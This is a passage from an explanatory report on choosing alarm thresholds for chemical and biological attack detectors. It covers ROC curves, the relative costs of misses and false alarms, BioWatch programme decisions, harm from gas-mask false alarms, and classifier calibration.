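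Now lower the threshold slightly, so that D rises by ΔD and F rises by ΔF. The change saves π × ΔD × (cost of a miss) and adds (1 − π) × ΔF × (cost of a false alarm). Dividing both by the cost of a false alarm, and writing R for the cost ratio, shows that the change is worthwhile as long as

ΔD / ΔF > (1 − π) / (π × R)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The slope falls as the threshold falls, so the owner should lower the threshold until the slope equals the right side. Swets and colleagues give a more general version, which also counts the benefits of correct decisions, and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954).

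A low base rate makes the best slope steeper and so raises the best threshold, while a high cost ratio lowers it. When attacks are very rare, 1 − π is almost exactly 1, so the best slope is approximately 1 / (π × R). The base rate and the cost ratio then affect the best threshold only through their product, so making attacks ten times as frequent has the same effect as making the cost ratio ten times as large.

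The best threshold can change greatly with the base rate. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose makers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood. Clinics later used the same tests and thresholds on groups in which anywhere from 30 to 45,000 people per 100,000 were infected. If the harm from each kind of error had been the same in every group, the best slope would have ranged from about 3,000 down to about 1.

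The rule assumes that a higher score is always stronger evidence of attack. This assumption fails if, for example, diesel exhaust regularly scores higher than a thin cloud of agent. The curve may then have the required slope at several points, and the owner has to calculate the expected cost at each one. Retraining the classifier so that exhaust scores lower would be better.

### The same rule as a probability of attack

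The slope at a given threshold is also the likelihood ratio for a reading with that score, which is the score's frequency during attacks divided by its frequency in clean air. This is because lowering the threshold slightly adds alarms only from readings with nearly that score.

Bayes' rule says that the odds of an attack after a reading equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds beforehand are π / (1 − π). At the best threshold the likelihood ratio is (1 − π) / (π × R). Multiplying the two leaves odds of 1 / R, which is a probability of

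1 / (1 + R)

So the detector should sound the alarm whenever the probability of attack, given the reading, exceeds 1 / (1 + R). When the cost ratio R is 99, this threshold is 1%. When R is one million, it is just under one in a million. An operator can apply the rule in this form only if the detector's score is a true probability, and most raw scores are not.

In *Defining the Decision Framework and the Value of Exposure Information*, McKone and von Winterfeldt work through a military case that illustrates the rule at a much higher base rate. A commander has 100 soldiers and a 20% chance that a chemical agent is present. The agent would put unprotected soldiers out of action for five days, a loss of 500 soldier-days. Having them wear protective suits for six hours, during which they work at half effectiveness, loses the equivalent of 12.5 soldier-days whether or not the agent is present.

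A miss therefore loses 487.5 more soldier-days than a detection, and a false alarm loses 12.5, so the ratio of the two losses is 39. The commander should order suits on whenever the probability of attack exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the probability is already 20% without a detector reading, the soldiers should already be in suits.

The detector is useful to this commander because its silence can justify taking the suits off. McKone and von Winterfeldt give it a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 10%. If it stays silent, the probability of attack falls from 20% to about 0.6%, well below 2.5%. Using the detector cuts the expected loss from 12.5 soldier-days to 5.5. If it missed more than about 9% of attacks, the probability would stay above 2.5% even when it was silent. It would then be worthless to the soldiers, because they would have to stay in their suits whether or not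 it alarmed.

The best threshold for this commander is where the curve's slope is about 0.1, on the flat upper part where false alarms are common and misses are very rare. For a station where attacks are centuries apart, the best threshold is where the slope is thousands of times steeper.

### Applying the rule to the station

The station faces one attack in 1,000 years, a base rate of one in 262.8 million decisions. Suppose its owner sets the threshold that gives 90% detection and one false alarm a day. Over 1,000 years the station sounds 365,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 400,000 is real.

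Such figures are normal for rare threats. Swets and colleagues cite a calculation for the US Federal Aviation Administration that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage would raise five million false alarms for each true one, even though it caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless bags.

More specific tests would reduce false alarms, but an alarm would still probably be false. In 2005 the National Academies put the false positive rate at about one in 1,000 for antibody tests for biological agents and about one in 100,000 for a DNA test for a single sequence. If the station could run such tests every two minutes, it would get about 260 false alarms a year from the antibody test and between two and three from the DNA test. If the station detected 90% of attacks, it would have to average less than one false alarm in 1,100 years for an alarm to be more likely real than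 false.

To judge a threshold, the owner has to compare its predictive value with the cost ratio, because a low predictive value alone doesn't show that the threshold is wrong. The table gives the best operating point for three cost ratios.

| Cost ratio | Best slope | Threshold | False alarms a year | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,628 | 3.98 | 9 | 61% | 1 in 15,000 |
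| 1 million | 263 | 3.44 | 76 | 80% | 1 in 96,000 |
| 10 million | 26 | 2.90 | 490 | 91% | 1 in 540,000 |

If a missed attack is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold gives about three false alarms every two weeks, and only one alarm in 96,000 is real. The alarms are still worth having, because missing one attack would be worse than 96,000 false alarms. A reading exactly at the threshold has a one in a million chance of being an attack, which is just enough to justify an alarm. Most alarms come from readings above the threshold, which have a higher chance, so the average is one in 96,000.

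The best detection rate at that cost ratio is only 80%. An owner who insisted on 90% would have to accept 365 false alarms a year, and the total expected cost would rise from the equivalent of about 280 false alarms a year to 465. Having no detector would cost the equivalent of 1,000 a year, because an attack costs as much as a million false alarms and happens once in 1,000 years. The detector therefore reduces the expected cost at both settings, but by more at 80%.

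An owner who is unsure of the cost ratio can also calculate how much a wrong guess would raise the expected cost. If the true ratio is one million, setting the threshold for 100,000 raises the expected cost from 280 to about 395, and setting it for 10 million raises it to about 575. In this example, overestimating the ratio tenfold is worse than underestimating it tenfold.

Only the product of base rate and cost ratio matters, so the rows also show the effect of attack frequency. With a cost ratio of one million, the third row gives the best threshold if attacks happen once in 100 years, and the first row gives it if they happen once in 10,000 years. Nobody can estimate the frequency of chemical or biological attacks at a particular site to within a factor of ten, so the best detection rate for this detector could reasonably be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

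These results depend on the far tails of the assumed normal distributions, where a real detector may behave very differently. They also rest on the assumptions that every false alarm does equal harm and that people respond to every one. If operators stop responding, extra alarms provide less protection than the table indicates.

### Why "a miss is worse" does not settle the question

Many people argue that designers should always favour detection because a missed attack is so much worse than a false alarm. For this reason, the National Academies' *Risk Assessment in the Testing, Evaluation, and Use of Standoff Detectors* recommends tuning detectors that spot chemical clouds from a distance so that they minimise misses, even if false positives increase.

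The appendix illustrates the choice with 100,000 "threat situations", of which 100 involve a real attack. At a lenient setting, with false positive and miss rates of 1% each, the detector gives about 1,000 false alarms and misses one attack. At a strict setting, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, it gives about 100 false alarms and misses ten attacks. Real attacks account for 9% of alarms at the lenient setting and 47% at the strict one.

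The lenient setting adds about 900 false alarms and prevents nine misses. It is the better choice if missing an attack does more harm than 100 false alarms, which seems likely for nerve gas.

At the station, however, the base rate is 262,800 times lower. Of the same two settings, the lenient one is better only if a miss does more harm than about 26 million false alarms. The recommendation may well reverse, even though the detector, its error rates and the harm from an attack are the same.

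The appendix's advice is sound for threat situations, in which a commander already has reason to fear an attack and a one in 1,000 chance of one is plausible. An attack is less likely when a detector runs day and night in a peaceful city. According to the main text of the same study, the National Research Council's *Testing and Evaluation of Standoff Chemical Agent Detectors* (2003), an attack is quite unlikely in most settings, so precautions usually have drawbacks and no benefit. In the appendix, the best balance also depends on the consequences of each error, but the advice to favour detection does not account for how often each error has a chance to occur.

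Kaivanto and Steel (2019) draw the same lesson for science in general. Philosophers have long argued that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm. Kaivanto and Steel use signal detection theory, the theory behind the ROC curve, to show that setting such a standard of evidence also requires considering the base rate.

According to the appendix, a contract that caps the share of a detector's alarms that are false is also useless, because that share depends mostly on how often enemies attack, which the designer can't control. A buyer can instead specify a detection rate and a false positive rate.

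The appendix's formulas are worth checking before use, because the one for the probability of an attack when the detector is silent instead gives the share of alarms that are false. The correct probability is π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]. At the station, with 90% detection and one false alarm a day, silence lowers the probability of attack from one in 263 million to about one in 2.6 billion.

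### Fixing a limit on false alarms instead

Many owners would rather not put a number on the harm from a missed attack or guess how often attacks happen. They can instead set the highest false alarm frequency they will tolerate and choose the threshold that detects the most attacks within that limit. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They proved in 1933 that a rule that alarms when the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant has at least as high a detection rate as any other rule with the same false positive rate.

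The cost calculation produces the same kind of rule. Both approaches use the same ROC curve and differ only in how they choose a point on it.

Specifications often include limits of this kind. In Carrano, Jeys and colleagues' *Chemical and Biological Sensor Standards Study* (2005), a panel assembled by DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed 98% detection for four scenarios, ranging from troops on a supply route to a release inside a building. The panel allowed between two false positives a year and one a month when the response would seriously disrupt operations, and between one a month and one a week when it would be less disruptive. Manufacturers advertise in similar terms. PSI's *CB SIGMA Spec Sheet* (2023) claims less than one false alarm a month in a city for a network of four sensors.

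Anyone setting a limit on false alarms has to specify whether it applies to each detector or to the whole network. If 100 detectors each produce two false alarms a year and any of them can set off the general alarm, the city gets 200 false general alarms a year.

A limit on false alarms also implies a cost ratio. An analyst can use the slope at any point on the curve to calculate the cost ratio that would make that point the best one. The table shows these ratios for the station.

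| False alarm limit | Detection rate | Cost ratio at which this limit is best |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 90% | 6.8 million |
| One a week | 77% | 640,000 |
| One a month | 64% | 130,000 |
| Two a year | 48% | 23,000 |

An owner who sets a limit of two false alarms a year implicitly treats a missed attack as about 23,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the owner thinks the true ratio is closer to a million, the limit is far too strict. The detector would miss more than half of all attacks, when the owner would, on reflection, accept more false alarms to catch more of them.

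The table also shows how hard the DARPA panel's figures are to meet. A detector that makes a decision every two minutes can achieve 98% detection with two false alarms a year only if its attack and background distributions are about 6.4 standard deviations apart. The station's are 4.27 apart, so no threshold would meet both figures.

Another weakness of a fixed limit is that it does not adjust to changes in the threat. If intelligence suggests that an attack has become 100 times as likely, the threshold that minimizes expected losses falls, but a limit of one alarm a month keeps the actual threshold where it was. Carrano and colleagues therefore recommended that sensors have a "knob" so that users can accept more false positives when the threat is high and fewer when it is low.

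A limit on alarms makes most sense where the response has a fixed capacity. A laboratory that can run only one confirmatory test a week cannot check a second alarm that week, so its capacity determines the limit. Setting a limit also does not require an estimate of the base rate, the least certain number in the cost calculation. An owner can use both methods by setting the limit that staff can handle, calculating the cost ratio it implies, and asking whether anyone would defend that ratio in public. If nobody would, the station needs more staff or a better detector.

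Fixing only the detection rate is harder to justify. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false positives. A manufacturer can meet that specification with a device that sounds almost constantly.

### Why the area under the curve misleads

Developers often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it. An area of 0.5 means that the detector does no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that it perfectly separates readings taken during an attack from those taken in clean air. Swets and colleagues explain the area as the share of randomly drawn pairs, each with one attack reading and one clean-air reading, in which the attack reading scores higher.

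The area under the ROC curve does not depend on any threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors before anyone knows where they will operate. But it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the station can use only a tiny part of that range. One false alarm a day corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.14%. On a graph 20 centimetres wide, all the operating points with fewer alarms than that lie within about 0.3 millimetres of the left edge, and the rest of the area comes from false alarm rates that nobody would tolerate.

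A detector can therefore have a larger area than another and still be much worse in use. We can compare the station's detector with a hypothetical one whose attack scores average only 3.5 standard deviations above the background but vary half as much as the station's.

| | Station detector | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.9987 | 0.9991 |
| Detection at a 1% false positive rate (seven false alarms a day) | 97% | 99% |
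| Detection at one false alarm a day | 90% | 85% |
| Detection at one false alarm a month | 64% | 20% |

The rival detector has a larger area under the ROC curve because it rarely gives an attack a very low score. That helps only at thresholds low enough to produce more than two false alarms a day. At one false alarm a month, the station's detector catches three times as many attacks as the rival because it gives some attacks scores high enough to exceed a strict threshold.

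Both areas would also look excellent in a published table, and the difference between them would look like rounding error. A developer who chose between the two classifiers on area alone would pick the wrong one.

The remedy is to compare detectors only over the range of thresholds at which they might operate. For classifiers in general, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* recommends measures that score performance only across the relevant thresholds, where people know them or can at least set bounds on them. At the station, cost ratios between 100,000 and 10 million correspond to alarm thresholds between attack probabilities of about one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. A simpler option is to publish the detection rate at a few stated false alarm frequencies, such as one a day, one a week and one a month.

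In 2005, Carrano and colleagues listed the comparison of ROC curves as a subject for further study and named the area under the curve as one possible method.

### Drawing the curve for a real sensor

The DARPA panel called ROC curves essential for developing and testing chemical and biological sensors. It found that existing test methods measured the lowest concentration a sensor could detect against artificial backgrounds, but not how often the sensor would give false alarms in use. A detection limit means little without the probability of detection and the false alarm rate, since a sensor that alarms at everything will also alarm at very low concentrations of agent.

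A chemical or biological sensor needs a family of ROC curves, not the single curve that may be enough for a medical test, because the distribution of attack scores depends on how much agent reaches the inlet. Suppose a thinner cloud at the station raises the average score by 3 standard deviations instead of 4.27. At the threshold suited to a cost ratio of one million, the detection rate falls from 80% to 33%, while the number of false alarms stays the same. A single detection rate for "attacks" is therefore an average over an assumed mixture of dense and thin clouds.

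The right mixture is very uncertain. For anthrax, the panel estimated that a sensor must detect somewhere between 0.3 and 100,000 particles per litre of air to prevent a dangerous dose, depending on factors such as particle size and breathing rate. It concluded that no single sensitivity is ideal. Its graphs fix the detection rate and plot the concentration the sensor can detect at that rate against the false positive rate. *3D ROC analysis for detection software used in water monitoring* also objects that the ordinary curve leaves out concentration, and adds a third axis to the graph.

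The background matters as well. The same sensor has one curve in a desert and another in a city, where the air contains a wider range of interferents. The most direct way to measure each curve would be to release agent in each place many times, which is illegal and dangerous. Carrano and colleagues proposed a workaround:

1. Run the sensor in real environments, with no agent present, and record its raw signals.
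2. Expose it to known concentrations of agent in a sealed chamber and record those signals too.
3. Combine the two sets of signals on a computer, as if the agent had been released into each environment.
4. Run the detection software on the combined signals at many thresholds, and count detections and false positives.

The third step is the least reliable. The computer can add the sensor's signals if they combine additively, but if dust changes how the sensor responds to agent, adding them gives the wrong attack distribution and therefore the wrong detection rate. The panel advised combining the raw signals, where engineers understand the physics, before applying the software. The false positive rate is more reliable because it comes from readings of real air.

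The acceptable operating point depends heavily on the job. *ROC-Curve Approach for Determining the Detection Limit of a Field Chemical Sensor* (2007) tested an ion mobility spectrometer used to detect a chemical marker in diesel fuel. It defined the detection limit as the lowest concentration that gave 90% detection with 10% false positives, and found a limit of 2 to 4 parts per million by weight. A 10% false positive rate may be tolerable for an inspector who tests a few fuel samples and can repeat a doubtful one, but at the station it would mean 72 false alarms a day.

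BioWatch had no such curve. In 2015, GAO assessed the programme's tests using a framework from the National Research Council's 2004 review of testing methods for biological point detectors. It found that the Department of Homeland Security had never set the performance requirements needed to interpret the results. Without a measured curve, a required detection rate or a stated cost ratio, nobody could calculate whether the stricter Ct cutoff of 2011 reduced false alarms enough to justify the added risk of missing an attack.

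## What a miss and a false alarm cost

The threshold rule needs a value for the harm done by each kind of error. The harm from a miss is only the extra harm compared with a detected attack, and the harm from a false alarm is whatever people lose by responding to it, so both depend on the response. If nobody would respond to an alarm, neither error would add any harm, and the detector would be useless at any threshold.

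### What a timely alarm would have prevented

Suppose a release would kill 1,000 people without an alarm and 900 with one. A miss then results in 100 additional deaths. The other 900 people die whether or not the alarm sounds, so their deaths should not affect the threshold.

An alarm meant to stop people from breathing the agent has to be very fast. The National Academies concluded in 2005 that everything from collecting the sample to starting protective measures has to take less than three to five minutes. If a detector takes ten minutes, lowering its threshold does nothing for the people already in the cloud. A two-minute warning is also more useful to soldiers who carry masks than to commuters without them, who can do little except leave.

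A slower alarm can still save lives if the disease is treatable. The National Academies describe a BioWatch planning scenario in which giving antibiotics within three days to everyone exposed would prevent nearly all the deaths. If the detector misses the attack, treatment has to wait until people fall ill and a doctor makes the diagnosis. In *Evaluation of Biological Agent Clinical Sampling and Analysis*, Bishop, Cubeta and colleagues (2025) expect the first sign of a biological attack to come from the US military's medical system wherever effective air sampling is lacking.

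*BioWatch Analysis of Alternatives* (Disraelly, 2014) gives estimates of the delay. It is testimony to Congress about a study that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried out for the Department of Homeland Security to compare ways of detecting a biological attack.

| First to detect the attack | Time to detection | Days until antibiotics: anthrax | Plague | Tularaemia |
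|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous detector on site | 6 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Filters taken to a laboratory, as in BioWatch | 34 hours | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Doctors | 4 to 13 days | 5 | 6 | 14 |

A miss does harm by delaying treatment. If the filters miss an attack, people wait about two days longer for antibiotics if the agent is anthrax, and 11 days longer if it is tularaemia.

The study assumed a very efficient response, in which distribution points open 24 hours after officials decide to use the national stockpile, the whole population gets antibiotics that day, and everyone takes the full course. GAO noted in 2015 that the speed of the response is largely outside Homeland Security's control, so the number of lives that faster detection would save is uncertain. If officials spent two days debating a positive anthrax filter, doctors would have recognized the attack from their patients by then,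 and a miss by the detector would have led to almost no additional deaths.

*Saving Sisyphus* (2021), a report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former US officials, argues that patients arriving at hospitals are far more likely to alert officials well before BioWatch does. If that were always true, a BioWatch miss would do no extra harm. Disraelly's figures contradict it for attacks that the filters catch, with detection after 34 hours rather than four days. But in the same modelling the filters caught only about 42% of outdoor attacks that caused more than 100 casualties, so doctors would be the first to detect most of them.

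### Detection-adjusted casualties

The Institute for Defense Analyses had to compare fast systems that miss many attacks with slower ones that miss fewer. It used a measure called detection-adjusted casualties, which averages the casualties from detected and undetected attacks, weighted by how likely each is:

Detection-adjusted casualties = D × (casualties if detected) + (1 − D) × (casualties if missed)

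Suppose an anthrax attack causes 2,000 casualties if an autonomous detector catches it, 3,500 if filters catch it and 10,000 if doctors notice it first. These casualty figures are invented, but the detection rates below come from the study.

| | Detection rate outdoors in Chicago | Detection-adjusted casualties | Detection rate in Grand Central Terminal | Detection-adjusted casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
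| Autonomous detector | 23% | 8,160 | 82% | 3,440 |
| Filters and laboratory | 42% | 7,270 | 99% | 3,565 |

The slower system does better outdoors because it misses fewer attacks, and the two are nearly equal indoors. The study found the same pattern with its own casualty models. It also estimated similar costs for 50 cities over 20 years, $3.7 billion for filters and $4.2 billion for autonomous detectors. Homeland Security cancelled its autonomous detector in April 2014 because, according to GAO, the analysis did not confirm an overwhelming benefit to justify the cost of switching.

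Detection-adjusted casualties include the casualties from a miss, 6,500 for the filters in this example, but not the effects of false alarms. A detector that sounded every day would do very well on this measure, since it would also sound on the day of an attack. Disraelly lists false positive rates among the factors the study did not quantify. The measure can help to choose between systems whose thresholds are already fixed, but anyone who used it alone to set a threshold would keep lowering the threshold.

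None of the study's options used a trigger to decide when to collect a sample. Besides the two sensor systems in the table, the options were relying on doctors and giving personal air samplers to people such as police officers. A separate analysis for Homeland Security examined triggered collection in 2018. According to GAO, it concluded that triggers alone could not improve on BioWatch cost-effectively, and the department cancelled the project that September, partly because the triggers gave so many false alarms.

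Triggered collection reduces laboratory costs only if the trigger rarely goes off, and someone must act on the early result for it to save lives. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who assessed the cancelled project, doubted that anyone would act on it. They advised Homeland Security to drop the field test that followed the trigger, because officials would still wait for a laboratory result before taking any drastic step.

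### What responders spend on nothing

The consequences of a false alarm range from minor to severe. Homeland Security's plans distinguish low-consequence responses, such as sealing a building's vents or keeping people out, from high-consequence ones, such as giving antibiotics to the general population. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports that a BioWatch result inconveniences some jurisdictions but seriously disrupts others.

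The false alarm at the 2008 Democratic convention in Denver led to no public action, but Chris Lindley, who headed Colorado's emergency response, told the Los Angeles Times that hundreds of people sat in rooms debating quarantine and antibiotics. If 300 people spent the full six hours on it, the alarm took up 1,800 working hours, about a year of one person's work.

Closing a station would cost far more. James McDonnell, who was then in charge of replacing BioWatch at Homeland Security, told the newspaper that he would "probably" seek to close Pennsylvania Station in New York if a trigger sounded and a handheld test confirmed a dangerous pathogen.

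The next table shows roughly how much the choice of response can change the cost ratio. It assumes that a timely alarm would save 1,000 lives and values each at $10 million, which is about what US federal agencies use. The response costs are invented.

| Response to every alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off a building's ventilation for an hour | $1,000 | 10 million |
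| Hold a six-hour meeting of 300 officials, at $100 an hour each | $180,000 | 56,000 |
| Close a station, delaying 200,000 people by two hours, at $25 an hour each | $10 million | 1,000 |

Shutting off ventilation would probably save fewer lives than closing a station, but the two ratios would be equal only if it saved one ten-thousandth as many. A city with a cheap first response can therefore justify a much lower alarm threshold than a city whose only plan is to evacuate.

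Detector users have found it hard to say how many false alarms they would accept. *Acceptance Criteria Framework for Autonomous Biological Detectors* (Dzenitis, 2006) sets out requirements for detectors in New York's transit system, developed with a panel that included the city's health department, police and transport agencies. The requirements list the acceptable probability of a false positive as "To be completed later," although the panel specified 128-bit encryption and clocks accurate to within one minute.

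The panel usefully distinguished false positives that a human reviewer dismisses from those that reach the committee that has to act. A dismissed false positive takes up the reviewer's time, but only one that reaches the committee can lead to a station being closed.

### Protective suits and gas masks

A false alarm burdens soldiers mainly by keeping them in protective gear. To get their cost ratio of 39, McKone and von Winterfeldt assumed that 100 soldiers in suits work at half effectiveness for six hours. The actual loss depends on the task and the weather, because the suits trap body heat and hard work in hot conditions can make the wearer ill.

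The loss from a false alarm also depends on how soon someone gives the all-clear. If the soldiers could take their suits off after one hour instead of six, a false alarm would lose about 2.1 soldier-days instead of 12.5. The cost ratio would rise to about 240, so the commander should order the soldiers into suits when the probability of attack exceeds 0.4%, rather than 2.5%.

Protective equipment can also kill. Iraq launched 18 missile attacks on Israel in 1991, and Israelis put on gas masks in case the warheads were chemical. All the warheads were conventional, so the sirens were false alarms for chemical attack, although they correctly warned of missiles.

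*Untoward effects of gas masks during Persian Gulf war* (1991), a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that seven people suffocated because they had left the plastic seal on the filter. The missiles killed two people directly. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that residents put the seals back after each alert to make the filters last longer, then forgot to remove them the next time.

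People who used their masks correctly could also be harmed. *Complications from supervised mask use in post-operative surgical patients during the Gulf War* (1999) describes three severely ill hospital patients who wore masks during the first attack. One developed an abnormal heart rhythm, one began bleeding again in the gut, and one had a severe anxiety attack. Some Israelis needlessly injected themselves with atropine, a nerve agent antidote that can poison someone who has not been exposed.

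Israel had about five million people at the time. If everyone wore a mask in all 18 attacks, one person suffocated for every 13 million times someone put on a mask. At that rate, if everyone in a city of one million put on a mask once a day, about 28 people would suffocate each year.

The rate would probably fall with practice. Newspapers were already reporting an eighth death on 25 January, a week after the first attack, so nearly all the suffocations happened early. By then the authorities had ordered people to throw the seals away. *Emergency preparedness and response in Israel during the Gulf War* (Barach, Rivkind and colleagues, 1998) found that deaths from suffocation, heart attack and stroke rose abruptly on the first day, and suggests that much of the extra risk came from the length of the first alert, 140 minutes. Fear of the missiles may explain some of the heart attacks, but not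 why people left their filters sealed. The first false alarm in an untrained population may therefore do much more physical harm than the twentieth, although later ones also reduce trust.

### Why armies accept alarms that cities reject

US forces have used biological triggers for years in the Middle East and South Korea, where false alarms are common. When one sounds, troops put on masks and suits, then take them off and go back to work. "In the military, you can always live with an occasional false alarm," Stephen Reeves, a retired Army major general, told the Los Angeles Times. He said living with false alarms was not possible with the public.

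The costs of a miss and a false alarm differ between armies and cities. Soldiers have masks and training, so an alarm can prevent much of the harm from an attack, and a false one slows their work and makes it uncomfortable for a while. Most city residents have no masks, so an alarm protects them less, and a false one may cause panic or close a station. The cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm is therefore usually lower in a city. Attacks are also less likely there than on a battlefield. Both are reasons to set a higher threshold in a city.

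An agency that is held responsible for missed attacks but does not pay for false alarms has a reason to set the threshold too low. A commander who sets a low threshold sees how the false alarms affect the troops the detector protects. Homeland Security, by contrast, runs BioWatch while local authorities carry out much of the response, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports that some of them find the system costly to their own budgets.

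This problem appears in the plans for BD21, the programme meant to replace BioWatch. The Commission expected BD21's algorithm to allow one false alarm a day at each location. The programme compared this with collecting a filter every day, which BioWatch staff already do. The Commission replied that responding to an alarm takes far more people and resources than collecting a filter, and that localities might be unwilling or unable to respond every day. Homeland Security hoped to install as many as 9,000 devices. If each had its own location, one false alarm a day at each would add up to about 3.3 million a year across the country.

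### Working backwards from one false alarm a day

The invented station also gives one false alarm a day when it is set to detect 90% of attacks. An owner who chooses that setting implicitly treats a miss as about 6.8 million times as bad as a false alarm.

On average, though, the station sounds only about 400,000 false alarms for each attack it detects. The two numbers differ because some alarms are much stronger evidence of an attack than others. The table divides the station's false alarms into two equal groups by score.

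| Alarms | False alarms in 1,000 years | Attacks detected in 1,000 years | False alarms per attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring half | 182,500 | 0.86 | 213,000 |
| Lower-scoring half | 182,500 | 0.04 | 4.4 million |
| All | 365,000 | 0.90 | 406,000 |

The higher scores account for nearly all the detections. Raising the threshold enough to halve the false alarms would reduce the detection rate only from 90% to 86%. Among readings exactly at the threshold, there are 6.8 million false alarms per attack.

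The owner can use the average to judge whether the detector is worth running at this threshold, and the figure at the threshold to judge whether to move it. If the true cost ratio is below about 400,000, the station would do better with no detector than with this setting. If it is between 400,000 and 6.8 million, the detector is worth having but the threshold is too low. The owner should lower the threshold further only if the ratio is above 6.8 million.

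The implied ratio also limits how much the response to an alarm can cost. If a miss costs $10 billion, as in the earlier table, a threshold that produces one false alarm a day is best only if each false alarm costs about $1,500. That might cover shutting off the ventilation for an hour, but not closing a station.

### When the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 100

Owners rarely know the cost ratio precisely. Suppose the station's owner knows only that it lies between 100,000 and 10 million. The next table gives the expected yearly cost of three thresholds, measured in multiples of the cost of one false alarm. Each threshold is the best for one ratio in that range.

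| Threshold chosen for a ratio of | Cost if the true ratio is 100,000 | Cost if it is 1 million | Cost if it is 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 48 | 395 | 3,860 |
| 1 million | 97 | 280 | 2,110 |
| 10 million | 498 | 575 | 1,340 |
| No detector | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The middle threshold never costs much more than twice what the best available threshold does, and it never costs more than having no detector. The lowest threshold, chosen for a ratio of 10 million, costs about five times as much as no detector if the true ratio is 100,000. The middle threshold is the best choice for an owner who can't narrow the range and wants to avoid a large mistake.

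An owner who is willing to put probabilities on the three ratios can be more precise, but the best threshold depends on which cost is uncertain. Suppose all three ratios are equally likely. If the cost of a miss is uncertain, the owner should use its average, which depends mostly on the largest value. This gives a ratio of 3.7 million, and the best threshold for that ratio produces about 230 false alarms a year. If the cost of a false alarm is uncertain, the owner should average that cost instead. This gives a ratio of 270,000, and the best threshold produces about 24 false alarms a year.

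The cost of a false alarm is much easier to estimate than the cost of a miss, because false alarms happen and a city can record how many people responded, how long they spent and what they closed. After a few dozen false alarms, the city would know their cost fairly well, but its estimate of the cost of a miss would still depend on models of attacks that have never occurred.

### Can anyone weigh lives against delayed trains?

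Many people object that lives and disruption do not belong on one scale, so any cost ratio is arbitrary. No measurement can establish how many delayed commuters should count as much as one death, and reasonable people would choose very different numbers.

An owner who refuses to state a ratio still has to set a threshold, and any threshold implies a ratio. Calculating that ratio lets other people see the choice and dispute it.

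Both a miss and a false alarm can kill people. Seven suffocations in 18 attacks is about 0.4 deaths per alert. If masks would have saved 1,000 people in a chemical attack, a miss would have caused about 2,600 times as many deaths as a false alarm. Ordering people to put on masks was therefore justified whenever the chance of a chemical warhead exceeded about one in 2,600. This calculation doesn't require putting a price on a life, but it counts only deaths.

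The objection is harder to answer when misses and false alarms harm different people. A single ratio adds up the losses of commuters, taxpayers and possible victims as if they were one person, so it cannot show whether those losses are divided fairly. The local authorities who pay for the false alarms therefore have a good claim to help choose the ratio.

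## When a score can be read as a probability

An owner with a cost ratio R can compare a detector's output with 1 / (1 + R) only if that output is a true probability. Software often labels a classifier's score "confidence", but ordinary training does not guarantee that a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability.

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Writing s for the score, perfect calibration means

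P(attack | s = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A classifier's score can be read as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the readings that score 0.3, for example, come from attacks. Engineers also use "calibrating" to mean adjusting an instrument against a reference chemical, which is a separate task. A classifier can output the wrong probabilities even when the instrument that supplies its data is well adjusted.

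Machine learning papers often test a weaker property. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration only for the class the classifier ranks first. In a detector that distinguishes sarin, mustard and background, that class is almost always background, so this test would barely check the probability assigned to sarin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) notes that the full set of probabilities can matter in safety-critical work, where an unlikely outcome may have severe consequences.

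### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

The ROC curve measures discrimination, the ability to give attacks higher scores than clean air. Discrimination is independent of calibration. Suppose a detector scores every attack 0.6 and all clean air 0.4. It ranks them perfectly, so the area under its curve is 1, but its scores are wrong as probabilities because every reading that scores 0.6 is an attack and none that scores 0.4 is. A detector that always returned the station's base rate, about 4 in a billion, would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish attacks from clean air.

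A reliability diagram shows how well a detector is calibrated. The analyst sorts test readings into bins by score, then plots the share of readings in each bin taken with agent present against the bin's average score. For a calibrated detector, the points lie on the diagonal. The table gives the numbers for such a diagram from an invented laboratory test of 10,000 readings, 405 of them with agent present.

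| Score | Readings | Average score | Share with agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 9,000 | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 500 | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 150 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

This detector overstates the chance of agent in every bin. Its ranking is still sound, because the share of cases with agent rises from each bin to the next.

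### Why the usual measures miss errors in high scores

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the readings. In the table it is only 2.65 percentage points, because nine tenths of the readings are in the lowest bin. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 20 points. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (s − y)², where y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score could result from a problem with either one.

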